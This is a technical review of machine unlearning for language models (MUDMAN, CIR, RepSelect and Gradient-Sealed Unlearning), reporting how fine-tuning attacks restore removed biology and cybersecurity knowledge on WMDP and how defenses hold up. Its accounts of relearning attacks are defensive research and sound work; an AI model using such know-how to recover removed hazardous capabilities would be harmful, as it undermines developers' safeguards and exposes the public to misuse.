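MUDMAN, short for "Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking and Normalization", combines a single relearning copy with the sign mask. Call the main model's weights $\theta$ and the copy's weights $\theta_c$. The algorithm also keeps a running average of retain gradients, $r$, which starts at zero. Each pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. At fixed intervals, including the first pass, discard the old copy and make a new one: $\theta_c \leftarrow \theta$.
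2. Draw one batch of retain text and one batch of forget text.
3. Compute the retain gradient on the main model and add it to the average: $r \leftarrow \mu r + (1-\mu)\,g_r$.
4. Train the main model on the retain set: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_r\, r$.
5. Train the copy to be good at the forget set: $\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - \alpha_c \nabla L(D_f;\theta_c)$.
6. Compute the unlearning gradient $g_u$ on the copy.
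7. Divide it by its length: $g_u \leftarrow g_u / \lVert g_u \rVert$.
8. Set $g_u$ to zero for every weight where its sign differs from the sign of $r$.
9. Apply what is left to the main model: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_u\, g_u$.

The constants $\alpha_r$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_u$ are learning rates, and $\mu$ sets how slowly old retain gradients fade. With $\mu = 0.9$, the newest batch counts for a tenth of the average.

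The method averages the retain gradient across batches because a single batch is a poor guide to what would harm the model in general. This takes no extra memory, since the program has to store a retain gradient anyway. *GRU* smooths its retain gradient in the same way before projecting. Sondej and colleagues also tried averaging the unlearning gradients, but this didn't help. Apparently the method needs an accurate estimate of which changes do harm, but only a rough one of which changes cause forgetting.

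However, if raising a weight helps with one kind of text and harms another, the two slopes cancel in the average and the weight looks safe. The team tried adding up absolute values instead, which counts every effect as harm, and then a compromise that discounted the helpful effects. The compromise worked much better than absolute values, but the plain sign rule beat both. They also tried updating only a chosen percentage of the weights, ranked by how much forgetting each offered relative to the disruption it caused. The best percentage was around 50%, about the share that the sign rule keeps, so they dropped the extra setting.

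The copy is meant to reactivate dormant circuits so that backpropagation can find them again. This is a hypothesis, and Sondej and colleagues didn't check whether particular circuits go dormant and reactivate. MUDMAN trains one copy for longer and updates the main model along the way, whereas TAR starts a new attack at every update. Using several copies with the same total computing did no better, possibly because each copy had to relearn the same things.

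Computing the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model with different weights doesn't weaken the protection for retained abilities, because the mask compares each entry of that gradient with the main model's retain gradients. The resulting step is harmless to those abilities to first order, but it isn't guaranteed to make the main model forget.

Normalisation deals with a practical problem: the unlearning gradients shrink late in the process, and forgetting slows down. Dividing by the length keeps the strength constant. The team compared several versions on pythia-14m with Python as the target, measuring the forget loss after 600 passes of unlearning and 300 of relearning:

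| Normalisation | Forget loss after relearning |
|---|---|
| None | 4.80 ± 0.14 |
| Each weight matrix separately | 7.61 ± 0.48 |
| All matrices together, after masking | 7.60 ± 0.49 |
| All matrices together, before masking | 8.51 ± 0.55 |

A loss of 4.80 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.8 percent for the correct next token, while a loss of 8.51 corresponds to 0.02 percent. Normalisation therefore clearly helped, but the three versions are too close to rank with confidence given their error ranges. Normalising before the mask makes the step shorter when few weights pass, which is sensible, whereas normalising afterwards would restore it to full length.

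### What the experiments found

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on pythia-14m, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, training only the MLP matrices that had worked best when they compared modules. One task was to remove Python, as in the fading experiment. The other was to remove knowledge of molecular biology, using a biology subset of the Pile, a large text collection, while preserving performance on the rest of the Pile.

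The team ran the same kind of automatic search as in the comparison of modules, with 300 to 800 trials for each method and each version of MUDMAN with a part removed. In the loss experiments, retain loss could rise by at most 0.05.

MUDMAN ended with a higher forget loss than TAR on every model and task. The paper reports a 40 percent improvement but does not break it down by experiment. Removing the mask worsened results by far the most, and the mask accounts for most of the advantage over TAR. Removing the relearning copy or the normalisation usually worsened results too, but in some setups it made no difference or slightly improved them.

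They also measured accuracy on WMDP biology questions, which only Llama-3.2-1B could answer better than by guessing. It scored about 45 percent at first and 43.5 percent after the relearning stage alone, so 43.5 percent is the baseline. Unlearning was allowed to lower MMLU accuracy by at most one percentage point, excluding questions on biology and health. On this test all three parts of MUDMAN clearly helped, and the mask again mattered most, but the improvement was modest and accuracy was still well above guessing.

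An attempt to remove a tendency toward cruelty was only partly successful. The forget set contained questions and answers about abusing animals, and the retain set contained harmless answers from the same collection. Masking helped somewhat, but the relearning copy didn't help at all. The team suggests that cruelty may be "shallower" than a skill or a body of knowledge. The choice of unlearning loss made more difference than any part of MUDMAN. The team again measured loss after relearning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have behaved less cruelly.

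### How far the comparison can be trusted

To fit TAR into the same single loop, Sondej and colleagues left out its initial step, which scrambles representations. Tamirisa and colleagues had found this step crucial for keeping accuracy low before an attack. The 40 percent gain is therefore over TAR's meta-learning core rather than the full published method. The experiments also used much smaller models than the 8-billion-parameter one that TAR was designed for.

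Relearning lasted only 120 to 300 passes, counting both forward and backward. If each update takes one forward and one backward pass, that is at most about 150 updates, compared with 500 steps in most of the attacks on TAR and 10,000 in the tests of filtered models. The searches also selected settings by their results after this same relearning stage, which was fair to all the methods but favours settings that work well against one particular attack.

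The team tried to bring capabilities back only by fine-tuning, and they list jailbreaks and prompts with worked examples among the tests still to do. They also tried relearning with LoRA but dropped it because the results were too erratic, probably because some LoRA matrices happen to start from favorable values. That is a good reason to leave it out when comparing methods, but a real attacker could try many starting values and keep the best. The team relearned on the forget data itself, and they recommend Deeb and Roger's test on separate facts for settling whether a capability was really gone.

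A commenter on the progress report, who had devised that test with Deeb, raised several of these problems. The commenter found the fall in WMDP accuracy surprisingly small for a model whose loss on biology text had risen by 0.3, and saw this as part of a pattern in which meta-learning methods do poorly against attacks they were not trained on. For high-stakes uses, where nobody knows the attack in advance, the commenter expected adding random noise to the weights, as UNDO does, to work better.

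The reply agreed that the fall was "underwhelming" but attributed it to the method still not being selective enough and to the biology texts overlapping little with the WMDP questions. It also pointed out that the relearning had used the same biology collection as the unlearning. An unfamiliar attack therefore can't explain the weak result. The reply said that meta-learning had seemed fairly general against attacks outside the training, but that nobody had checked this rigorously. TAR has trouble with unfamiliar kinds of fine-tuning, which gives the commenter's worry some support.

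The commenter also objected to a plot in which the unmasked run badly damaged the retain loss, and suspected that better settings would have avoided most of the damage. According to the reply, a lower learning rate would indeed have helped, but training would have taken much longer. The reply's more careful claim is that masking achieves the same forgetting with the same disruption using less computing. The main experiments also don't show whether masking reaches a more lasting result or just reaches the same result sooner, because every trial had the same computing budget.

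The reply described a newer technique that, with a more closely targeted forget set, cut WMDP accuracy from 40 to 28 percent with very little rise in retain loss. It needed neither a relearning copy nor any training on retain text. Its main change was to remove irrelevant representations from the activations before computing the gradients, so much of what a mask would otherwise have to filter out never enters the update.

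## Removing shared features from the signals that form the update

The technique in that reply appears to be an early form of Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang published in September 2025. CIR takes the two vectors whose outer product forms the update and removes from each whatever it has in common with many other texts. This assumes that the features a hazardous fact shares with other texts are not what makes it hazardous.

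### How much two facts share

Sondej and Yang computed the update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in Llama-3.2-1B and compared it with the updates for unlearning other facts. For "The capital of Spain is Madrid" the cosine similarity was 0.84, which they describe as unlearning Spain's capital 84 percent as strongly as France's. They did not train the model to forget anything. As Sondej and colleagues explain in *RepSelect*, the figure comes from a single forward and backward pass, so it predicts the damage from a first small step. A full run could do more or less damage.

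To see where such a high number comes from, take one token and one weight matrix. Let France have activation $a$ and module output gradient $g$, and let Spain have $b$ and $h$. Then

$$\cos(g\,a^\top,\ h\,b^\top) = \cos(g, h)\,\cos(a, b)$$

The updates can only be this similar if the two activation vectors are similar and the two gradient vectors are too. A similarity of 0.84 could come from 0.95 for the activations and 0.88 for the gradients. In the middle layer that Sondej and Yang looked at, the activations were very similar across facts, and the gradients somewhat less so. By the time the model reaches "is", it has processed almost the same sentence in both cases.

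The overlap shrank as the facts became less alike, from 37 percent for the fictional capital Solitude and 19 percent for Edoras to 7 to 10 percent for facts such as water containing hydrogen, and about zero for "The library is quiet". Incorrect facts showed no such overlap. An activation just before the answer can't depend on which answer follows, so at that position a true and a false ending to the same sentence can differ only in their gradients, which is a good reason to filter both vectors.

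### Why the damage appears in rows and columns

A step against France's gradient changes the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by $-\eta\, g_i a_j$. The slope of Spain's unlearning loss at that weight is $h_i b_j$. To first order, this one weight therefore changes Spain's loss by

$$-\eta\,(g_i h_i)(a_j b_j)$$

The first bracket depends only on the row and the second only on the column. If $a_j b_j$ is large, all of column $j$ tends to matter, and the same is true of rows. When Sondej and Yang plotted the damage for each weight, it did form stripes.

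Disruption masking and A-GEM have to use other retained text to estimate the damage, and the estimate never exactly matches the actual damage. Sondej and Yang tested how much this matters in one matrix. They used Italy's capital to decide what to filter, then measured the damage to the model's knowledge of Spain's capital and the unlearning's effect on a paraphrase, "France's capital is Paris". When they filtered single weights, the damage was 33 percent as large as the effect on the paraphrase. Filtering whole rows and columns reduced this ratio to 5 percent.

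One likely reason is that a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns has $mn$ weights but only $m+n$ rows and columns, so a judgement about a whole row or column can draw on more evidence than one about a single weight. The test is only an illustration, because it covers one fact and Italy is an unusually close stand-in for Spain. A developer would rarely have such a good match for a hazardous fact.

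Removing a row of the update is the same as setting one coordinate of $g$ to zero, and removing a column does the same to $a$. Even removing individual rows or columns is too coarse, because networks store features in superposition, with a single coordinate helping to represent several features. CIR therefore removes directions, which can involve many coordinates.

### The algorithm

CIR treats each trained MLP matrix separately:

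1. Run the forget texts forward and backward through the model, and record the activation entering the matrix and the module output gradient at each token.
2. Compute the mean of the recorded activations and their principal components, which are the directions along which they vary most around the mean. Do the same for the gradients.
3. Go through the forget texts again. From each new activation and gradient, subtract the part that lies along the mean and the leading components.
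4. Form the update from what is left, apply it, and optionally train on a batch of retain text.
5. After each pass, recompute the means and components, because they drift as the model changes.

The first pass only collects data. If $\hat\mu$ is the mean activation scaled to length 1 and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the leading components, the third step computes

$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu, \qquad \tilde a = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

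and gets $\tilde g$ from $g$ in the same way. The update is then

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\sum_t \tilde g_t\,\tilde a_t^\top$$

Suppose the mean activation points along $\hat\mu = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the activation for France is $a = (3.8, 3.4, 0)$ and the activation for Spain is $b = (3, 4, 1)$. Without filtering, $a\cdot a = 26$ and $a\cdot b = 25$, so a step that shifts the matrix's output for France shifts its output for Spain 96 percent as far. Since $a\cdot\hat\mu = 5$, filtering subtracts $5\hat\mu$ from $a$ and leaves $\tilde a = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$. An update built from $\tilde a$ doesn't change the output for Spain, because $\tilde a\cdot b = 0$. Setting coordinates to zero couldn't have done this, because the shared direction uses the first two coordinates and zeroing both would also have deleted everything about France.

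The filter also weakens the intended effect. In the example, $\tilde a\cdot a = 1$, so the output for France shifts only 1/26 as far at the same learning rate. Sondej and Yang scale each unlearning update to a fixed length, which partly compensates for this.

The method removes 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, starting with the mean. Removing anywhere from 12 to 48 components worked about equally well, but removing only the mean worked poorly. The components can be computed from any text, but the forget set gave the best results. Each hazardous fact appears in only a few of the forget texts, while general English and general virology appear in most of them, so the components mostly capture the general features. Using the forget set also saves computation, because the same passes supply both the components and the updates.

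### Breaking MLP outputs

CIR can filter the gradient of any unlearning loss. Losses on the final output had left the model able to recognise the answers, so Sondej and Yang turned to losses on internal activations. They started from Circuit Breakers, which lowers the cosine similarity between the current and original residual streams on forget text until it reaches zero.

A model can lower cosine similarity without removing the original signal by adding a large vector in another direction. If the original activation is $(1, 0)$ and the new one is $(1, 10)$, the cosine is only about 0.1, but the dot product is still 1. Sondej and Yang therefore use the dot product, and they found that it disrupted the model much less for the same amount of unlearning.

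They also apply the loss to each MLP's output before it enters the residual stream. If $m$ is the current output and $m_0$ the original one, the loss is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ m\cdot m_0)}{\overline{\lVert m_0\rVert}^{\,2}}$$

where the denominator is the square of the average length of the original outputs. Dividing by it keeps later layers, whose outputs are longer, from dominating. While the dot product is positive, the gradient at an MLP's output points along $m_0$, so each MLP learns to write less of what it used to write. Unlike a loss on the final prediction, this one reaches the MLP without passing through later modules, which is close to what fading backpropagation was meant to achieve. An additional loss penalises changes to the residual stream on retain text.

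Sondej and Yang searched for the best layers in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. These are accuracies on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after relearning, in percent, with no retain training and a disruption limit of 0.5 percent:

| Layers | Circuit Breakers | CIR + Circuit Breakers | CIR + MLP breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 55.2 | 51.0 | 47.4 |
| 6–12 | 57.2 | 43.7 | 37.4 |
| 12–18 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 44.5 |
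| 18–24 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 48.2 |
| 24–30 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 41.0 |

Without CIR, the new loss had almost no lasting effect in any layer, but Sondej and Yang report that it improved results by 40 percent when combined with CIR. They chose layers 6 to 12, which also lets training skip the rest of the network.

### The WMDP tests

For the main tests, Sondej and Yang started from the pruned WMDP questions that Deeb and Roger used. They kept questions that had short answers and that Llama-3.1-8B could answer better than chance, which left 144 on biology and 203 on cybersecurity. The forget set had three plain sentences per question. Leaving unnecessary words out of these sentences greatly reduced disruption, presumably because the model also unlearns the padding, which is mostly harmless text.

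They set aside a fifth of the questions for development and reported results on the other 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions. Relearning used 80 percent of the facts behind these questions for 100 epochs, which left only about 20 biology and 30 cybersecurity questions for testing. The limit on disruption was 0.1 percent for CIR and 3 percent for the competing methods, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers. The unlearning took about four minutes on one GPU.

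The headline result is a ratio: CIR lowered accuracy after relearning 80 times as much as the best baseline in biology, and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. The conference abstract by Sondej and Yang has 30 and 6 instead. An independent test gives a better idea of the absolute effect. For *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, a different group used the same model, the same sets of questions, the 80/20 split and 100 epochs of relearning. They ran the MLP-breaking loss with and without CIR:

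| | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after relearning | MMLU | Rise in Wikipedia loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no CIR | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 | 36.4% |
| Biology, CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 | 0.1% |
| Cybersecurity, no CIR | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 | 13.2% |
| Cybersecurity, CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 | 0.1% |

The original model scored 64.0 percent in biology, 57.6 in cybersecurity and 65.1 on MMLU, where guessing scores 25. With CIR, biology accuracy stayed close to the level of guessing, but the model regained nearly half of the accuracy it had lost in cybersecurity. Both runs used the same loss, but the filtered run did far less damage and its removal of knowledge lasted far better. This is the best evidence for CIR, especially since the group used it as a baseline for their own method.

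These figures also show that the ratio is so unstable because it depends mostly on how close the baseline's fall was to zero. The score fell by 34.3 points, from 64.0 to 29.7. For that to be 80 times the baseline's fall, the baseline must have fallen by about 0.4 points, which is less than a tenth of one question in a 20-question test. If the baseline had fallen by a full point, the ratio would have been 34.

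CIR helped less with other losses. Adding it to RMU lowered biology accuracy after relearning by only 2.2 points, from 49.8 to 47.6 percent, so the result depends on combining the filter with a suitable loss. The combination with MLP breaking also worked in two other models. Relearning raised accuracy by 4.0 points in cybersecurity and 5.5 in biology for Gemma2-9B, and by 13.7 and 8.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

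### Does unlearning last only if it causes no disruption?

Sondej and Yang claim more broadly that unlearning lasts if it happens without disruption and is usually reversible otherwise. To support this, they did 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same relearning, and split each run at the point where the retain loss had risen by 0.1 percent. Relearning restored accuracy at most to about its level at that point, so it undid only what the model had unlearned afterwards. On the cybersecurity questions, continuing CIR to 1 percent disruption also produced little further lasting benefit. The model's probability of generating the answers kept falling, so the limited benefit wasn't just due to accuracy having reached the level of guessing.

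The pattern is striking, but Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 percent threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held. The same runs are therefore not an independent test of it. The split also separates early updates from late ones. In *RepSelect*, Sondej and colleagues report that after longer runs, models had forgotten more before relearning but resisted relearning less. So later updates might be fragile for some reason other than the disruption they cause.

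Results from 2026 contradict both halves of the claim if it is taken as a rule. In one CIR run for *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, loss on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.01 percent, but relearning still raised cybersecurity accuracy from 23.6 to 38.9 percent. Wikipedia loss may miss damage to the model's performance on text about computing, and some of the accuracy gain may come from better guessing. The evidence against the other half is harder to explain away. When the same group combined RMU with CIR to remove the dates of historical events, Wikipedia loss rose by 10 percent, but relearning raised accuracy only from 30.7 to 37.4 percent. With RMU alone, Wikipedia loss rose by 20 percent and relearning raised accuracy from 33.0 to 64.3 percent.

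A more convincing explanation is that disruption and reversibility have a common cause. The same group points to curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from a good value. Suppose unlearning has displaced the weights along a direction with curvature $\lambda$. In a simple quadratic model, each relearning step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the fraction left after $T$ steps is

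$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T$$

After 50 steps of relearning, half a percent of the displacement remains if $\eta\lambda = 0.1$, and 95 percent remains if $\eta\lambda = 0.001$. Directions that many texts use tend to be steep, so moving the weights along them does more damage, but relearning also corrects it sooner. CIR confines the update to flatter directions. On this account, a rise in retain loss indicates that the update has changed shared features, but the rise itself doesn't make the unlearning reversible.

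The argument relies on several approximations, including that the components CIR removes line up with the steepest directions on the relearning text. It also implies that recovery is slow but possible. At $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, 5,000 steps would leave less than 1 percent of the displacement. The group argues that facts missing from the relearning data wouldn't recover this way in practice, because the gradients along rare directions average out across examples.

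Even with CIR, unlearning changed the model's activations mostly along the leading components, and relearning reversed those changes first. Minor Component Unlearning therefore also removes the leading components from the activations inside the loss. Among runs that had forgotten equally well, combining the two methods lowered cybersecurity accuracy after relearning from 38.9 to 32.6 percent. Removing the same number of middle-ranked or random components had almost no effect, which supports the view that changes along the leading components make unlearning easier to reverse.

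### A softer filter

*RepSelect* is the successor to CIR. Sondej and colleagues add up the ordinary update over the whole forget set and apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of outer products in order of strength:

$$G = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The method uses the vectors $v_i$ as the leading directions for the activations and the $u_i$ as those for the gradients, so it doesn't need to store the activations or gradients themselves. It then shrinks the strongest 512 directions on each side instead of deleting a few dozen. It divides the part along direction $i$ by $\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 values, and applies the result as one update.

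There is a good theoretical reason to shrink directions by how much retained text uses them. Among all updates with the same approximate effect on retained text, the one that forgets most is proportional to

$$\Sigma_g^{-1}\, G\, \Sigma_a^{-1}$$

where $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices of the activations and gradients on retained text. Seen this way, CIR is a crude version of the same idea, with an infinite penalty on the top few dozen directions and none on the rest. A variant that follows the formula more closely, using the retain set and squared singular values, was best or nearly best in every comparison, and the team now recommends it.

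In the main tests, which used the earlier variant, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct biology answers an average probability of 16.0 percent per token. RepSelect lowered this to 2.0 percent, and relearning on other facts raised it to 3.8 percent. NPO lowered it to 13.7 percent, and the same relearning raised it to 14.8 percent. Rounding the weights to four bits, relearning on unrelated text, and training only in the directions outside the attacker's own top 512 all recovered less than relearning on the other facts did.

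RepSelect also casts doubt on the disruption rule. Allowing more drift from the original model's predictions on Wikipedia text kept lowering the probability after relearning, from 7.7 percent at the strictest limit to 0.5 percent at the loosest. General ability also fell sharply at the loosest limits, so part of the decrease is probably due to general damage to the model.

### Few facts, other languages and tendencies

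All of this concerns a few hundred facts, but Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more. Existing collections of hazardous text contain mostly harmless material. Writing better ones would take a lot of expert work, and publishing them would be risky.

A developer might also have to remove each fact in several languages. The update for "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped by 54 percent with the update for the German version and 48 percent with the Spanish one, but by only 16 percent with the Russian and 4 percent with the Portuguese. Portuguese and Spanish are closely related, so similarity between languages isn't enough to explain the differences. Sondej and Yang suspect that the German "ist" and Spanish "es" increase the overlap because they look like "is". These figures are for unfiltered updates.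 If the overlap lies mostly in common features, CIR would remove much of it.

Tendencies are a problem for CIR's assumption that shared components are not part of the target. A fact about one virus is rare even among texts on viruses, but every example of flattery contains flattery, so the components that CIR discards may include the target. In a comment on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, one of the researchers described an early attempt to remove a tendency to make threats. The model kept its general ability much better than with the baseline, but fine-tuning still brought the threats back, perhaps a little more slowly.

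*RepSelect* deals with this partly by briefly training the model to show the behaviour before computing the update. In later comparisons, it also helped to take the leading directions from the retain set, which contains similar prompts without the behaviour. This helped with facts about famous people too, so the reason it works can't be specific to tendencies. Results for tendencies remain much weaker than for facts. After relearning, answers describing cruelty to animals were 13 percent less probable per token in Llama-3.1-8B than without unlearning.

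Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, so a 50-token answer would be about a thousand times less likely, since $0.87^{50}$ is about 0.001. But that figure applies to one exact wording. The probability that the model gives some cruel answer could fall far less, because it can be cruel in many different words.

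## Closing the gradient paths by which a capability is relearned

CIR and the other methods so far change the gradient that a developer uses for unlearning. Relearning uses a different gradient, which an attacker computes while fine-tuning the released model. The developer can't alter the attacker's data or training code, but this gradient also depends on the released weights, so the developer can look for weights that make it small. The model should perform badly on the capability and also relearn it slowly. TAR pursues this by simulating attacks during training. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a measure that combines the current loss on the forget set with the difficulty of relearning it.

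### Early attempts to dampen relearning

The gradient for an MLP neuron's key vector $k$ has three factors: the input $x$, the slope $\sigma'(k \cdot x)$ of the activation function, and the dot product $g \cdot v$ of the module output gradient and the neuron's value vector. If any factor is zero, the gradient is zero. Before settling on MUDMAN, Sondej and colleagues tried to use the first and third factors to block relearning, in experiments on removing Python from pythia-14m.

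Researchers tried to remove the input by silencing the residual stream. The first MLP layer reads from the stream, so if the stream were all zeros, that layer's weights would get no updates and later modules would have no information about the context. The researchers also tried to make the dot product of each neuron's value vector and the incoming gradient zero by making the two perpendicular. A small change in the neuron's activation then doesn't affect the loss, so no gradient flows back through the neuron.

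They also tried adjusting the first MLP layer to shrink the gradient that the MLP sends back to earlier modules. One version targeted the gradient just before that layer, another the gradient before the normalisation step, and a third the total gradient on the residual stream. In the third, the MLP's contribution should cancel the gradient $g$ already on the stream. This requires $gJ = -g$, where $g$ is a row vector and $J$ is the MLP's Jacobian.

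Simpler methods based on ordinary backpropagation outperformed all of these. Sondej and colleagues consider this consistent with an earlier finding that meta-learning with second derivatives works no better than meta-learning without them, which takes less compute. That analogy is loose, and the neuron's gradients suggest a more direct explanation, that the dampening doesn't last. Making $v$ perpendicular to $g$ blocks the gradient for $k$, but $v$ still receives the gradient $s\,g$, where $s$ is the neuron's activation. Suppose $g = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$, $s = 2$ and the learning rate is 0.1. One relearning step moves $v$ to $(-0.2, 1)$. Now $g \cdot v = -0.2$, so $k$ can start learning on the next step.

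Silencing the residual stream is difficult because transformers normalise it before each MLP, which restores a weak signal to roughly its usual strength. A cancellation designed for one gradient may also fail for another, such as the gradient from different relearning text.

### A bound on the first step of relearning

The remaining factor is the slope of the activation function. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, use this slope in a method called Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU). They want it to work even for capabilities the model never had, which they call preemptive unlearning. In their setup, the developer has some data from a forbidden domain, and the attacker later fine-tunes on other data from the same domain. An attack counts as successful only if the model gains the capability and remains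 useful for other things.

Their theoretical argument covers one step of the attack. Let $S$ be a differentiable score for the capability and $g_a$ the gradient of the attacker's loss at the released weights. After a step with learning rate $\eta$, the score changes by

$$\Delta S = -\eta\,\nabla S \cdot g_a + O(\eta^2) \;\le\; \eta\,\Lambda\,\lVert \Pi g_a \rVert + O(\eta^2)$$

Here $\Lambda$ limits how fast the score can change as the weights move, $\Pi$ projects onto a set of sensitive directions, and $O(\eta^2)$ covers terms that are negligible for small steps. The capability can therefore grow in one step by at most the learning rate times $\Lambda$ times the length of the attacker's gradient within the sensitive directions.

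The bound assumes that the sensitive directions can be separated from the rest, so that movement in any other direction has no first-order effect on the capability. Li and colleagues describe this assumption as idealised, but it is easy to satisfy for a single step, because the direction of $\nabla S$ alone is enough. The bound does not cover two harder requirements, which are that the sensitive directions stay much the same over a whole attack and that a developer can block them without blocking other learning.

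A model that scores low on a capability can still have a large gradient for relearning it. Suppose a model's output on a forbidden question is $wu$, and the attacker minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(wu - 1)^2$. Two released models have $w = 0$, so both output zero, but $u$ is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises $w$ to 0.1 in the first model and 0.01 in the second, so the outputs become 0.1 and 0.001. Making $u$ ten times smaller makes the change in output a hundred times smaller, because $u$ scales both the gradient and the output.

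### Predicting which neurons an attack will use

Li and colleagues tested whether existing unlearning methods leave such gradients open. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on TOFU's 180 retained authors and withheld all facts about the other 20, so any later rise in extraction strength on the withheld facts would reflect new learning rather than recovery. They gave 80 of these facts to the developer and 160 to the attacker, then measured extraction strength on the attacker's facts before and after fine-tuning on them. It rose from 0.112 to 0.326 after unlearning with NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU.

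They next asked whether a developer could predict which neurons the attack would use. They briefly trained a copy of the model on the developer's facts and ranked the neurons in each layer by how far their average pre-activation, $k \cdot x$, had moved. They then returned to the original model, trained it on the attacker's facts and ranked the neurons again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.617, and the correlation was positive in all 24 layers. However, both sets of facts concern the same authors, and some neurons' pre-activations may move under any fine-tuning. Repeating the test with unrelated text would show how much of the correlation is specific to the forbidden domain.

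Finally, they blocked the gradients through the top 10 percent of neurons in each layer during the attack, leaving the forward pass unchanged and keeping each update the same magnitude as in ordinary fine-tuning. This reduced the gain in extraction strength by 24.35 percent, more than blocking the same number of random neurons did. The predicted neurons therefore matter, but the attack still achieved about three quarters of its gain with their gradients blocked. A real developer can't intervene in the attacker's training and would have to produce the same effect through the released weights.

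### How gradient sealing works

GSU has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on the developer's forbidden data.
2. Run the original and the copy on the same text and compare each gate's pre-activation, $q = k \cdot x$, at every token of the answer. Average the increases, counting any decrease as zero.
3. Choose the layers with the largest total increase relative to the usual size of their pre-activations. Within those layers, choose the neurons with the largest increases.
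4. Discard the copy, return to the original weights and train the whole model to push the chosen pre-activations down.

The final step minimises

$$L_{\text{sup}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{seal}} + \lambda_r L_{\text{ret}}$$

where $L_{\text{sup}}$ suppresses forbidden answers, $L_{\text{ret}}$ preserves ordinary performance, and $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_r$ set the weights of the other two terms. The seal loss is

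$$L_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; q - \tau)^2\right]$$

averaged over the forbidden text and the chosen gates. The threshold $\tau$ is negative. If it is −4, a pre-activation of −1 incurs a penalty of 9, and one of −5 incurs none.

The Llama and Qwen models use an activation function called SiLU, $\sigma(q) = q/(1+e^{-q})$, which is nearly flat for very negative inputs. Its slope is 0.5 at $q = 0$, about −0.053 at −4 and about −0.001 at −9. A gate's gradient is proportional to this slope, so if its other factors stay the same, it is about a tenth as large at −4 as at 0, and about 1/500 as large at −9. The negative sign also helps the defence. At −4, SiLU's output rises towards zero as $q$ falls, so a relearning step that should raise the neuron's activation pushes $q$ down further. The activation at −4 is only about −0.07, so the up and down projections also receive little gradient.

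A developer could instead penalise the length of the attacker's gradient directly, but that requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, whereas the seal loss requires only ordinary backpropagation.

GSU acts through the gates, which Sondej and colleagues had found to be the best target for unlearning. It also deliberately creates the inactive neurons described in the dormant-circuit hypothesis. The method depends on these neurons being as hard to reach for an attacker's gradient as they would be for an unlearning gradient.

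### Results on TOFU

Li and colleagues tested GSU on six models that had never learned the facts about TOFU's 20 forbidden authors. The developer and the attacker each had 200 facts about these authors, with different sets in one version of the test and the same set in another. Before the attack, all the defended models kept at least 95 percent of their original general performance.

The closest competitor in many of the comparisons was NPO+SAM, which trains NPO's unlearning to withstand small changes in the weights. These are the extraction strengths after five passes over the attacker's facts, in percent:

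| Model | No defence | NPO+SAM, different facts | GSU, different facts | NPO+SAM, same facts | GSU, same facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.33 | 13.73 | 12.40 | 8.17 | 8.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.41 | 21.39 | 19.89 | 8.61 | 9.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.63 | 21.33 | 18.03 | 7.28 | 8.88 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.69 | 5.07 | 4.44 | 3.60 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.36 | 22.80 | 21.81 | 8.09 | 9.31 |
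| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.92 | 93.03 | 92.85 | 48.08 | 45.08 |

When the defender had different facts from the attacker, GSU beat all eight competing methods on five of the six models. But it was no better than no defence on Llama-3.2-3B and on Qwen3.5-9B, the model that learned the forbidden facts most thoroughly. Results were much better when the defender knew the attacker's facts, although NPO+SAM then beat GSU on four models. The protection evidently transfers poorly even between different facts about the same people.

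Li and colleagues also recorded the highest extraction strength reached while the model still had 90 percent of its general performance. With different facts, this was 53.68 percent for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B and 86.17 percent with GSU, so by this measure the defence helped the attacker. Perhaps the undefended model lost its general abilities before it had learned as much.

### What the seal contributes

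The ablations used Qwen3.5-2B with different facts for the developer and the attacker. Averaged over the first five passes of the attack, extraction strength was 4.17 percent with the full method, 4.96 without the seal loss, 5.03 without the suppression loss and 5.22 with randomly chosen gates. Without the retain loss it was only 0.20, but the model's general performance had fallen to zero. These differences suggest that both the seal and the choice of gates help. The start and end of the attack tell a less favourable story:

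| Version | Before the attack | After ten passes | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.02 | 6.87 | 0.85 |
| GSU without the seal loss | 4.61 | 5.75 | 1.14 |
| GSU | 3.38 | 5.38 | 2.00 |

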